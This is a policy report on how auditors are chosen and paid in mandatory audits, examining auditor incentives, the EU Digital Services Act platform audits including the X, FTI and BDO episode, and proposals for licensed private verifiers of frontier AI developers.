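# Who should choose and pay the auditor in mandatory audits of online platforms and frontier AI developers

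## How an auditor's pay can bend its verdict

In an audit, an outsider examines an organisation and reports whether its account of itself is true or whether it has followed certain rules. When a law requires the audit, the audited company usually still chooses the auditor and pays its fee, an arrangement this report calls a company-pays audit. American companies with publicly traded shares have been audited this way since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same arrangement to the largest online platforms, and American lawmakers have begun to write legislation for private bodies to check frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

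Most people who rely on an audit did not commission it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) lists investors, lenders, employees and business partners as those who rely on audits of company accounts. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held that the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders" and to the investing public, and called this a "public watchdog" function.

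A company can have its own reasons to pay for a credible audit. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), a report commissioned by the American accountants' institute, finds that 94% of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange already published audited accounts before federal law required them. They did so because investors charge more for their money when they cannot trust the figures, so an honest company gains from an auditor whom investors believe. That incentive is weak when the people an audit protects do not finance the company. A teenager on a social network or a bystander harmed by an AI system does not lend the company money, so the company loses little if they doubt its auditor. In such cases the demand for a strict audit has to come entirely from the law, even though the company still pays the auditor.

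### Six powers behind "who pays"

Discussions of who pays the auditor conflate six powers that a law can give to different parties: choosing the auditor, setting the fee, paying it, dismissing the auditor, receiving the report first, and checking the auditor's work.

A company that chooses its auditor can look for the firm it expects to be most lenient. Whoever sets the fee decides how many hours of work the auditor can afford, and may be able to make the fee contingent, so that its payment or size depends on the result. Paying the auditor gives a company little influence if the sum is fixed and the company can neither choose nor remove the auditor, though it can still pay late. The power to dismiss the auditor, which in practice includes not renewing its contract, gives much more influence. A company with that power can replace an auditor, or threaten to, in order to get a milder verdict,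 which is called opinion shopping. The party that receives the report first can dispute a finding or press for softer wording before anyone else knows about it. Unless somebody checks the auditor's work, a false clean report may never be discovered.

Even in financial auditing, shareholders do not control the auditor, although the audit protects them and they ultimately bear the fee, which comes out of their company's money. In the United States, a committee of the board selects the auditor. EU law adds a shareholder vote, but *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2019) argues that shareholders at best ratify a choice that managers or the committee have already made.

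Scales of auditor independence can hide the effect of pay. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from its client at four levels: self-review; review by a second team in the same reporting line; audit by a separate organisation that the audited party pays, as in most third-party algorithmic audits today; and audit by an organisation that someone else both appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. An auditor that a regulator picks but the company pays falls between the top two levels, and this arrangement is one of the main proposals for reform.

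### The profit an auditor stands to lose

*Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why the threat of dismissal gives a company power over its auditor. The first year is expensive because a new auditor must learn the company's systems and check its opening figures. Later years cost less, so bidders compete for the work by setting the first fee below cost, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers the loss by charging more than its yearly costs later, which it can do because any replacement would have to pay for the same learning again. An auditor that is dismissed loses the remaining surplus, which economists call a quasi-rent.

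Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown a significant learning curve in auditing. This objection concerns the source of an auditor's surplus more than its effect. Whatever the source, an auditor that earns more from a client than it could by using its staff elsewhere would lose that extra income if the client left.

Suppose, then, that the auditor has found a breach and can either report it or pass over it. Reporting raises the chance of dismissal by some amount, *d*. The future profit from the client is *Q*. Passing over the breach carries a chance *p* of being caught, and being caught costs a penalty *L*, which takes in fines, damages and the loss of other clients. An auditor moved only by money gives an honest verdict when

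*d* × *Q* < *p* × *L*

Suppose an auditor earns 2 million euros a year from a client at a 25% margin, for an annual profit of half a million. If it expects to keep the client for eight more years, *Q* is 4 million, ignoring any discount for later profit. If an unwelcome verdict raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor 2 million on average. With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty for leniency must exceed 40 million, twenty times the yearly fee, for honesty to be more profitable.

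DeAngelo argued that such a penalty comes from the auditor's other clients, whose future profits act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez likewise set the penalty equal to the future profit from every other client, and they treat the loss of the client as certain. In the invented example, an auditor would need ten other clients of the same size to have 40 million in future profit at stake, or twenty such clients if dismissal is certain. A large firm would easily have enough clients, but a firm with five would not.

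The calculation changes again inside a large firm, because a local office or a single partner handles each client. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) covers 6,747 American companies and the 499 offices of the five biggest accounting firms that audited them. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up more than 0.2% of a firm's audit business, but a client made up about 8% of its office's on average. I apply the condition to these shares with the same invented 50 points and 5%, and assume that an exposed auditor would lose all its other clients. The firm as a whole then has an expected loss from leniency about fifty times its expected loss from honesty, while for the office the two are nearly equal.

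Reynolds and Francis, however, found evidence against this worry. Among 2,439 companies in financial difficulty, auditors were more likely to warn that the business might fail when the client was large relative to the auditor's office. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the larger lawsuits and more damaging publicity that large clients also bring, so *L* grows along with *Q*. This is good evidence that depending on one client's fees does not simply make auditors lenient. It is weak evidence about the effect of company-paid audits as such, because every company in the sample had one and the study assumes that auditors report objectively on small clients.

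### Which term each design changes

Rotation rules, which require a company to change its audit firm or the partner in charge after a set number of years, can lower *Q*. In the example, if the audit firm has two years left instead of eight, *Q* falls to 1 million and the penalty needed falls from 40 million to 10 million. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires rotation of only the lead partner, which reduces what that partner stands to lose but doesn't change the firm's *Q*. Limits on non-audit services (consulting, tax or other work that an audit firm sells to a company it audits) also lower *Q*. If the auditor earned a further 1 million a year from consulting for the same company, *Q* would be 12 million and the penalty needed would be 120 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes such limits for AI audits, along with cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and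 audited companies.

Assignment can lower *d*. When a regulator or other public body chooses the auditor, the auditor can displease the company without losing the work, as long as the public body does not act on the company's complaints. If *d* drops from 50 points to 5, the penalty needed drops to 4 million. But the auditor now has a reason to please the body that assigns it, which helps the public only if that body wants strict reports. Milder rules can also lower *d*. American companies must disclose an auditor's dismissal and any disagreement behind it, and EU law forbids dismissing an auditor over a difference of opinion on accounting or procedure. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out that the EU rule does not settle what happens when a company declines to reappoint its auditor.

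A pooled fund, which the audited companies pay into and which pays the auditors, stops any single company from controlling the size and timing of the fee. But if the company still picks the auditor and can replace it, an auditor replaced for reporting a breach loses the fees that the fund would have paid, so *d* and *Q* do not change. Pooling changes the condition only where the fund or a public body also chooses the auditor.

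A back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the audit to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully, raises *p*. At a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty needed is 8 million. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) give the theory behind this in a model where cheap auditors may collude with the manager and more expensive outside auditors will not. They find that the best contract may send in the outside auditors at random. In the same model, a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

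Liability raises *L*, but only up to the total a firm has to lose. For the six largest accounting firms, Antle and colleagues put the cost of judgments, settlements and legal defence at more than 1 billion dollars in 1993. But a small auditor with 10 million euros at stake, in capital and future business together, will give an honest verdict in the invented case only if the chance of being caught exceeds 20%, however large the statutory fines are.

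In two further designs, the company is no longer the auditor's client. In regulator testing, the regulator's own staff or contractors examine the company or its product, so no auditor depends on the company for future work. An auditor hired by the company's insurer could still lose the insurer's business, but the insurer pays the claims if the company causes harm. The table shows each design in its simplest form, though real schemes mix them.

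| Design | Chooses the auditor | Sets the fee | Pays | Dismisses | Receives the report first | Checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-pays audit | Company | Company and auditor | Company | Company | Company | Professional or public overseer, if any |
| Company-pays audit with rotation | Company, from firms still eligible | Company and auditor | Company | Company, or the time limit | Company | As above |
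| Assigned auditor | Public body | Public body or fixed scale | Company | Public body | Public body or company | Public body |
| Pooled fund without assignment | Company | Fund | Fund | Company | Company | Fund or public body |
| Pooled fund with assignment | Fund or public body | Fund | Fund | Fund or public body | Fund or public body | Fund or public body |
| Company-pays audit with back-checks | Company | Company and auditor | Company | Company | Company | Second auditor whom a public body picks |
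| Company-pays audit with heavier liability | Company | Company and auditor | Company | Company | Company | Courts, after harm |
| Regulator testing | Regulator | Regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Regulator | Regulator | Legislature, courts or public audit office |
| Auditor hired by insurer | Insurer | Insurer and auditor | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

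### Leniency without intent

The condition describes an auditor that knows the truth and decides whether to report it, but an auditor can also come to serve the company's interests (audit capture) without making that choice. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that this is the more common problem, and that people with a stake in a conclusion give more weight to the evidence for it and believe that they are being fair. The magazine CFO described one of the three researchers' studies, a simulated sale of a company, in which students playing the auditors consistently favoured their clients despite a reward for accuracy. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite studies in which professionals also showed this bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments in which mere affiliation with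 an interested party swayed people's judgements, even private ones made with clear incentives for objectivity, which suggests that the participants believed what they reported.

Some features of auditing make the bias worse. The auditor usually approves or rejects an account that the company has drawn up, and people accept a slanted proposal from someone else more readily than they would write one. The auditor knows the client, while the victims are, as *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) puts it, statistical. Leniency also builds up. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues sketch how bias can become fraud that nobody planned at the start. In their sequence, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, excuses something slightly worse the next year so as not to contradict itself, endorses a clear violation in the third, and by the fourth is helping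 to hide the history.

Penalties do little to deter unconscious bias, because an auditor who believes a lenient verdict is correct sees no offence to be caught for. The *p* in that auditor's mind is close to zero, so a larger *L* adds little deterrence. Unconscious bias is also hard to prove. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for a memo or email showing deliberate corruption, but unconscious bias leaves no such memo. Timing weakens the deterrent even for an auditor who knows the verdict is too lenient, since the client's displeasure is immediate and certain while the penalty is distant and may never come.

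The designs therefore differ in how well they address the two failings. Reducing *d* or *Q* removes part of the stake that produces the bias, so it should help with both. Raising *L* works mainly on auditors who knowingly bias their verdicts. Back-checks can do more than their role in the condition suggests if the results come back quickly, because they show a well-meaning auditor where its judgement has drifted. Assignment leaves some bias in place, because months of work alongside a company's staff create an affiliation no matter who made the appointment.

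How much of this happens in real audits is still in dispute. *Biases jeopardize audit quality*, published in the profession's own Journal of Accountancy, accepts that auditors are prone to unconscious bias but holds that learning to recognise it helps counteract it. Antle and colleagues looked for damage from non-audit services in 610 claims against the big accounting firms and found at most three that alleged it. The low count is weaker evidence against bias than it looks, because unconscious bias would leave plaintiffs little to allege, but the same reasoning makes the theory hard to refute from court records. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues themselves concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the power to hire and fire lowers audit quality.

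## Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates and supervises these services, and it named the first 19 in April 2023. Every year, each service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children (Article 34), and it must take measures to reduce them (Article 35). Each must also hire an outside auditor to check whether it has obeyed the law.

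### What Article 37 requires

Article 37, which Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces in full, requires platforms to pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with all duties in Chapter III of the DSA and with any code of conduct the platform has signed. The platform must give the auditor access to the necessary data and premises, answer its questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

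The independence rules address only some of the auditor's incentives. The auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can still sell advice on unrelated subjects. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for these audits, adds that the ban should not exclude the firm that audits the platform's accounts. An auditor may therefore stand to lose much more income from a platform than the DSA audit fee.

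No firm may audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years. The first audits covered a year that began in August 2023, so this limit cannot force a change of auditor before 2033. Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the platform can still hire another auditor the next year.

The auditor gives a conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion with a high level of confidence must explain why. Auditors call this result a disclaimer of opinion.

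A platform whose report is not fully positive has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". It may refuse the auditor's recommendations if it explains why and sets out any other measures it has taken.

### What the law leaves to the platform

The Delegated Regulation defines the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted". Before choosing, the platform itself checks whether a candidate is independent, competent and objective. The platform and the auditor then sign a written agreement that covers which obligations to audit, the timetable, how to request data and how to settle disputes. The auditor must annex this agreement and any engagement letters to its report. The platform may not use contract terms or incentives to steer the auditor's methods or conclusions.

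Audits under the Digital Services Act are ordinary company-pays audits, in which the platform holds every power except checking the auditor's work. No public body has to approve the platform's choice of auditor, and the platform receives the report before regulators do. Neither Article 37 nor the Delegated Regulation requires the platform to explain a change of auditor, although American law requires publicly traded companies to do so.

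Outsiders also have no reliable way to learn what the audits cost. The rules do not require the audit report or the contract to state the fee. An engagement letter annexed to the report might show it, but platforms may remove confidential information from the public version. (The supervisory fee that the largest platforms pay to the Commission is a separate charge.) Without knowing the audit fees, outsiders cannot estimate how much profit an auditor would lose if it lost a client.

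The law provides only a weak check on the auditor's work. Each year's auditor must assess whether the platform complied with Article 37 in the previous audit, but does not repeat the earlier tests. The platform also chooses this auditor. If it chooses the same firm again, the firm only has to explain how it kept its assessment objective.

The platform also influences the standard it is audited against. It gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base its audit criteria on them. Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that these benchmarks can only be metrics. He points out that an auditor that also adopts the platform's interpretation of the law ends up testing whether the platform complied with its own interpretation.

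### The first two rounds

The Commission announced that the first reports had been published (Agence Europe, *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports*, 2024). EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In the second round, in late 2025, the number of audited services with published reports rose to 23.

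KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, counted 84% of overall opinions as negative in the first round and 83% in the second (*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, 2026). These figures show that auditors do not always protect their clients, but the overall opinion is a poor guide to how strict they are, because one failed obligation out of dozens is enough to make it negative. Of the conclusions on single obligations, 11% were negative in the first round and 6% in the second.

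The negative conclusions are concentrated in duties that an auditor can easily check. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can contest the decision. In the second round, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative. On Article 34(1), the core duty to assess systemic risks, 5% were negative, 32% were positive and 45% were positive with comments. In the remaining 18%, the auditor reached no conclusion.

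The first round had similar results. Albert's review of all 19 reports finds that most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments, and that only X received negative ones. The comments were mild. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. This let them avoid judging whether the platform should have assessed a particular feature.

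Holznagel's reading of the reports helps explain why the audits found so few problems. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel could not find anywhere in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the DSA. EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where available. Under one of these definitions, Facebook suspends a user for 24 hours, and only in the country concerned, after seven infringements in a year.

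EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms, although recommender systems are a main source of the risks that Article 34 covers. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram do not save a user's choice of this feed, but EY did not raise the problem.

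KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as a steady improvement. Some of the improvement may well be real, since platforms had a year to fix the problems the first auditors found. But KPMG's percentages add up to 100 without the cases in which an auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds a conclusion that was negative the year before, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

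### The guidance on obligations under investigation

Auditors withhold conclusions mainly because of guidance from their own industry. In a position paper, the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35. The gaps extended beyond those two articles. Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped at Facebook and six that KPMG skipped at TikTok.

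The ECG's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen and that could change the conclusion. This is partly persuasive, because the Delegated Regulation requires a high level of confidence and an open investigation is a sign that a regulator suspects a breach. Article 37 also allows for cases where an auditor cannot express an opinion. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if a clear conclusion later conflicts with the Commission's findings, though they do not say so.

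Holznagel finds no legal basis for the practice, and his argument is stronger. Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. The platforms had not obstructed the auditors either, since EY reported that Facebook cooperated fully. An auditor never knows everything that other people know, so the ECG's reason would excuse auditors from judging almost anything. The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to adapt their methods and run tests when outside indications give them reasonable doubts. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as such an indication, so on his reading it should lead to more testing.

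A disclaimer can also spare the platform from having to respond. The platform must respond to any recommendations it receives, but the Delegated Regulation requires auditors to make them only when a conclusion is negative or "positive with comments". An auditor that reaches no conclusion may still make recommendations, as X's first auditor did on keeping documents.

### X, FTI and BDO

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the ECG's position. Its *Independent Audit* (2024), completed that August, gave conclusions on the obligations under investigation, including negative ones on Articles 34(2) and 35(1).

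Article 34(2) requires risk assessments to consider factors including recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. FTI wrote that it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" assessments. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, for example, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI wanted it to assess the risks that the policy might create. On Article 35(1), FTI found that X judged its safeguards only by how much content its systems had missed and users had then reported. FTI also could not confirm that X had adapted its algorithms to the risks it had identified.

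FTI was lenient on at least one obligation. It found that X had completed its first risk assessment late and called this non-compliance, but rated the obligation "positive with comments", a grade that the Delegated Regulation reserves for platforms that complied.

X responded a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It accepted several smaller points and fixed a contact page that FTI had found faulty, but it refused to act on the recommendations under Article 34(2). It argued that the article's meaning was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, so it would wait for that decision. It listed no alternative measures. According to Albert, X also declined to act on the recommendations under Article 35.

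X hired BDO, an ECG member, for the second round. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO withheld its conclusion on ten provisions because the Commission was investigating them. BDO said it lacked the documents behind the proceedings and so could not design adequate tests. All its other conclusions were positive or positive with comments. The table shows the results for six obligations in both audits.

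| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | X's reply to FTI | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15(1), transparency reports | Negative | Promised changes to its next report | Positive or positive with comments |
| 28(1), protection of minors | Negative | Declined, pending Commission guidelines | Positive or positive with comments |
| 34(1), yearly risk assessment | Positive with comments | Next assessment met the deadline | No conclusion |
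| 34(2), factors to consider | Negative | Declined, pending Commission decision | No conclusion |
| 34(3), keeping the documents | No conclusion | Stores risk assessments in a dedicated folder | Positive or positive with comments |
| 35(1), reducing the risks | Negative | Declined | No conclusion |

The result on Article 28(1) may be more telling than the withheld conclusions on which critics have concentrated, because that provision was not under investigation at X. FTI had objected that X took its users' word for their age and had recommended real age checks. X declined and said it would wait for the Commission's guidelines, which came out on 14 July 2025, two weeks after BDO's audit period ended. BDO still found X compliant. X may have improved its checks in the meantime. FTI may also have asked for more than the law requires, since X objected that the DSA does not oblige platforms to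 collect extra personal data to establish a user's age. The two ratings alone do not show whether X's compliance improved or BDO was more lenient than FTI.

Two of BDO's conclusions on Article 37 are hard to defend. BDO rated X positive on the duty to respond to the previous audit because, it said, X's reply set out measures for any non-compliance that FTI had identified. But on Article 34(2), the reply contained a refusal and no measures. X may still have complied, because the law permits a reasoned refusal, but BDO did not give that reason. On the auditor's independence, the Delegated Regulation tells an auditor to assess the previous year's audit so that it does not have to judge itself. Yet the checks BDO describes cover its own independence and do not mention FTI's.

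BDO also gave an odd overall opinion, "Negative (Qualified)", although it had reached no negative conclusion and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

Changing auditors did not protect X from enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined it 120 million euros for breaching transparency duties, including faults in its public advertisement database and in researchers' access to data. BDO had withheld its conclusions on both. In the published decision, the European Commission (2026) addressed a claim about the independent audit's conclusions under a separate heading, but found X in breach. The investigation of X's risk management was still open at the time of the fine.

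### The third round and the Commission's response

By 1 December 2026, platforms had published only some of the reports for the third round. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors had again withheld conclusions. KPMG did not assess how TikTok protects minors, meets its transparency duties or lets users report illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating those areas. Auditors therefore now also leave out areas that national regulators are investigating. Deloitte left out seven areas at the marketplace Shein for the same reason, so audits are covering less as regulators open more cases.

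The Commission has had chances to address this. Its November 2025 report on the DSA had to cover the designation of the largest platforms and the law's overlap with other legislation, but its remit did not include the audits (European Commission, 2025). When Albert wrote, after the fine on X, the Commission had taken no formal position on the disclaimers.

The European Commission has been stricter where it has already found a breach. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for correcting the faults behind the fine. Under the plan, the Commission will receive the results of an independent external audit of the changes. X must carry out any recommendations in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, whereas Article 37 would let it refuse. The Board for Digital Services, an EU body that helps coordinate enforcement, still called the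 audit measures insufficient.

### Is this audit capture?

Albert asks whether the DSA has "already fallen victim to audit capture". The events at X fit that description. After an auditor gave unwelcome conclusions, X replaced it with BDO, and could predict from the ECG's guidance that BDO would withhold the conclusions that had caused the trouble. Because BDO reached no conclusion on Articles 34(2) and 35(1), it was also not obliged to give X recommendations on them.

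The other platforms fit this pattern less well. Only two of the 19, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second round. About 16 of the 19 had received a negative overall opinion, so at least 14 or so kept a firm that had given them one. AliExpress seems to have moved in the opposite direction from X. KPMG withheld its conclusions on AliExpress's risk management in the first round. By the third round the auditor was FTI, which found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. Pornhub kept FTI after the firm rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors, and received the same rating the next year.

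These cases show that a strict auditor can find and keep clients. They are weaker evidence that platforms tolerate strictness when it has serious consequences for them. A negative overall opinion does little harm to a platform's reputation when nearly all of its competitors have one, and most negative conclusions concern matters such as late notices. X's first audit was the only one in that round with negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, and X did not keep the auditor, but one case does not show how often that would happen.

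Several factors other than fees account for much of the leniency. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 are vague, and auditors are reluctant to declare a breach of a standard that nobody has defined, which would explain why they are strict on notices and mild on systemic risks. But capture would produce a similar pattern, because platforms have the most to lose from a strict reading of those articles, which could force them to change their recommender systems.

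Auditors' fear of contradicting the Commission explains the disclaimers better than fees do. An auditor appointed by a public body would have the same fear, perhaps more strongly, so assigning auditors would not end the disclaimers. However, FTI's audit shows that the other auditors did not have to issue them.

A third possible explanation is that the market is new. Most of the first auditors came from financial auditing and had no earlier DSA reports to learn from. If so, the problems should fade with experience. Some reports have become more thorough, but the disclaimers have not faded after three rounds.

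The evidence suggests that vague duties and professional caution produced most of the weakness in these audits, and that the DSA lets each platform choose how cautious an auditor to hire. A platform can get a cautious audit without threatening its auditor, by hiring a firm whose industry body has announced in advance when its members should withhold a conclusion. Calculating what an auditor loses by being honest leaves this out, because the platform makes its choice before the audit begins.

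Readers cannot tell from the published reports how much the fees matter. The reports give the auditors' conclusions and vaguely describe their methods, but they do not explain why a contract ended. FTI may have declined to continue, or BDO may have offered a lower price. Readers also cannot tell whether a positive conclusion is correct. They could test this by comparing auditors' conclusions with the Commission's later findings, but auditors who follow the ECG's guidance give no conclusion on the obligations those findings would cover. If the Commission required them to give one, its decisions would provide a check on the auditors.

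## The case for letting the company choose and pay

A defender of company-paid audits can accept most of the criticism of the first DSA rounds. The duties were vague, no public body licensed the auditors, and nobody could stop a lax auditor from selling audits the next year. Better public rules might fix these faults without changing who hires the auditor. The most developed version of this argument comes from writers who want government-licensed private bodies to oversee AI companies.

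### What a company can offer as a buyer

An auditor of an AI system often has to invent the test. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, includes an example from Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence. A client of hers in the car industry worried that an AI system would distract drivers, and no standard test measured that. A company in this position knows better than an official choosing from a list what its product does and whether it needs an expert in driving, biology or software security. But Chowdhury's clients come to her because they want to know how their product behaves. A company that hires an auditor only because the law requires it can use the same knowledge to find one that will miss the problem.

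Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that government is too slow and too poor for the job. His example is the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks the money to do so properly although both parties support the controls. He also cites government's fixed pay scales and long hiring procedures, but concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes found able staff. *On Private Governance*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a state's rules ought to be predictable and hard to change because a state can seize property and imprison people. A private body has no such powers, so it can safely revise its tests whenever it learns something.

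AI auditors also see trade secrets. Ball expects companies to share more with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use the information against them. He is probably right about ordinary commercial secrets, but a company may trust its auditor with evidence of a breach because it expects the auditor to keep that evidence from the regulator.

When the company pays, the cost falls on the business that creates the risk instead of on taxpayers. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) add that oversight then depends less on government budgets. These are good reasons to make companies pay, but they don't show that companies should choose the auditor, because a government could pick one and send the company the bill.

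Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, argue mainly that competition would produce better tests for AI. Companies invest billions in making AI more capable, but only 2% of AI research concerns safety, according to a 2024 estimate that Hadfield and Clark cite. In their view, engineers on the public payroll gain little from inventing a better test, while a firm that could sell it to every developer would gain a great deal and investors would have a reason to back the firm.

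Reputation is supposed to keep those competitors honest, as in DeAngelo's argument about an auditor's other clients. This could work in AI if, as Ball expects, developers need a good name to sell to large corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. If those customers distrusted certificates from a lax verifier, developers would want a strict one. At present, customers could hardly tell a strict verifier from a lax one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in the Fathom essay that even clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends public research on the quality of auditors, including whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

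### Regulatory markets, step by step

Hadfield and Clark see two problems with how rules for AI get written. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. If industry writes the rules instead, unelected people decide how much danger or discrimination society must accept, which is the democratic deficit. In their scheme, government decides what oversight must achieve and competing firms work out how to achieve it. They call these firms private regulators because the firms could write rules for their clients, monitor compliance and, with government authority, collect fines. Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon.

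1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. For biological weapons, they propose "high confidence" that the best known attacks on a model would not help non-state groups produce listed toxins.
2. The government licenses private regulators. In the example, these are companies that do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A panel of experts judges whether each applicant's methods would give the required confidence, and raises or refines the requirement as it learns.
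3. The government sets a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed firm. The developer chooses the firm, pays it and may switch to another.
4. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say that they do not compete on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the required outcome to keep its licence.
5. The government audits the results. It might compare accident rates among cars under different private regulators, or check samples of bank transactions for money laundering. It can then attach conditions to a lax firm's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

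Competition among private regulators is harmless only if the government's audits work. If officials cannot measure the outcome, a private regulator can cut its price by testing less, and nobody will notice that the public is less protected.

Hadfield and Clark also want private regulators to work across borders. They imagine seven that check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally. Country A licenses all seven, country B licenses numbers 1 to 6, and country C licenses numbers 4 to 7. A company that hires number 1 can sell in A and B, while hiring number 4 would let it sell in all three. Hadfield and Clark present this as a way to spare companies from complying with many different regimes. It also gives private regulators a commercial reason to be strict, since those that satisfy the most demanding government can offer clients access to more markets. That incentive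 weakens if governments yield to lobbying, and Hadfield and Clark accept that companies might lobby a country to license a private regulator it had rejected.

### Ball and Fathom on licensed verifiers

Ball's version is voluntary. A government commission licenses several private bodies, and a developer can choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's models cannot sue the developer for compensation unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

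Ball proposes a shared penalty to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient verifier. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax verifier, and B's model causes a major harm. The commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and both companies would then lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier that attracts careless clients. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. The commission might hesitate even then, especially if the verifier has many clients, because revocation would punish careful companies too.

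Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, has turned the idea into model legislation, and American lawmakers have taken up parts of it. Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, stress that the IVOs would design and run the tests themselves. Ball's commission could revoke a licence for negligence or misconduct, and Hadfield and Freedman would also let the government remove a verifier whose methods new technology has made obsolete, even if it had done nothing wrong.

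Several advocates have ties to the field they want to shape. Clark's are the most direct, since Anthropic would fall under such rules. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers.

### When a market produces good auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) formally models such a market, with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods, which cost more than clients will pay. An auditor that invests loses one unit of money per client, while one that doesn't breaks even but detects nothing. Each company sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to develop its AI safely. Unsafe companies develop faster and usually beat safe ones to a large prize, but they risk a disaster that wipes out the gain.

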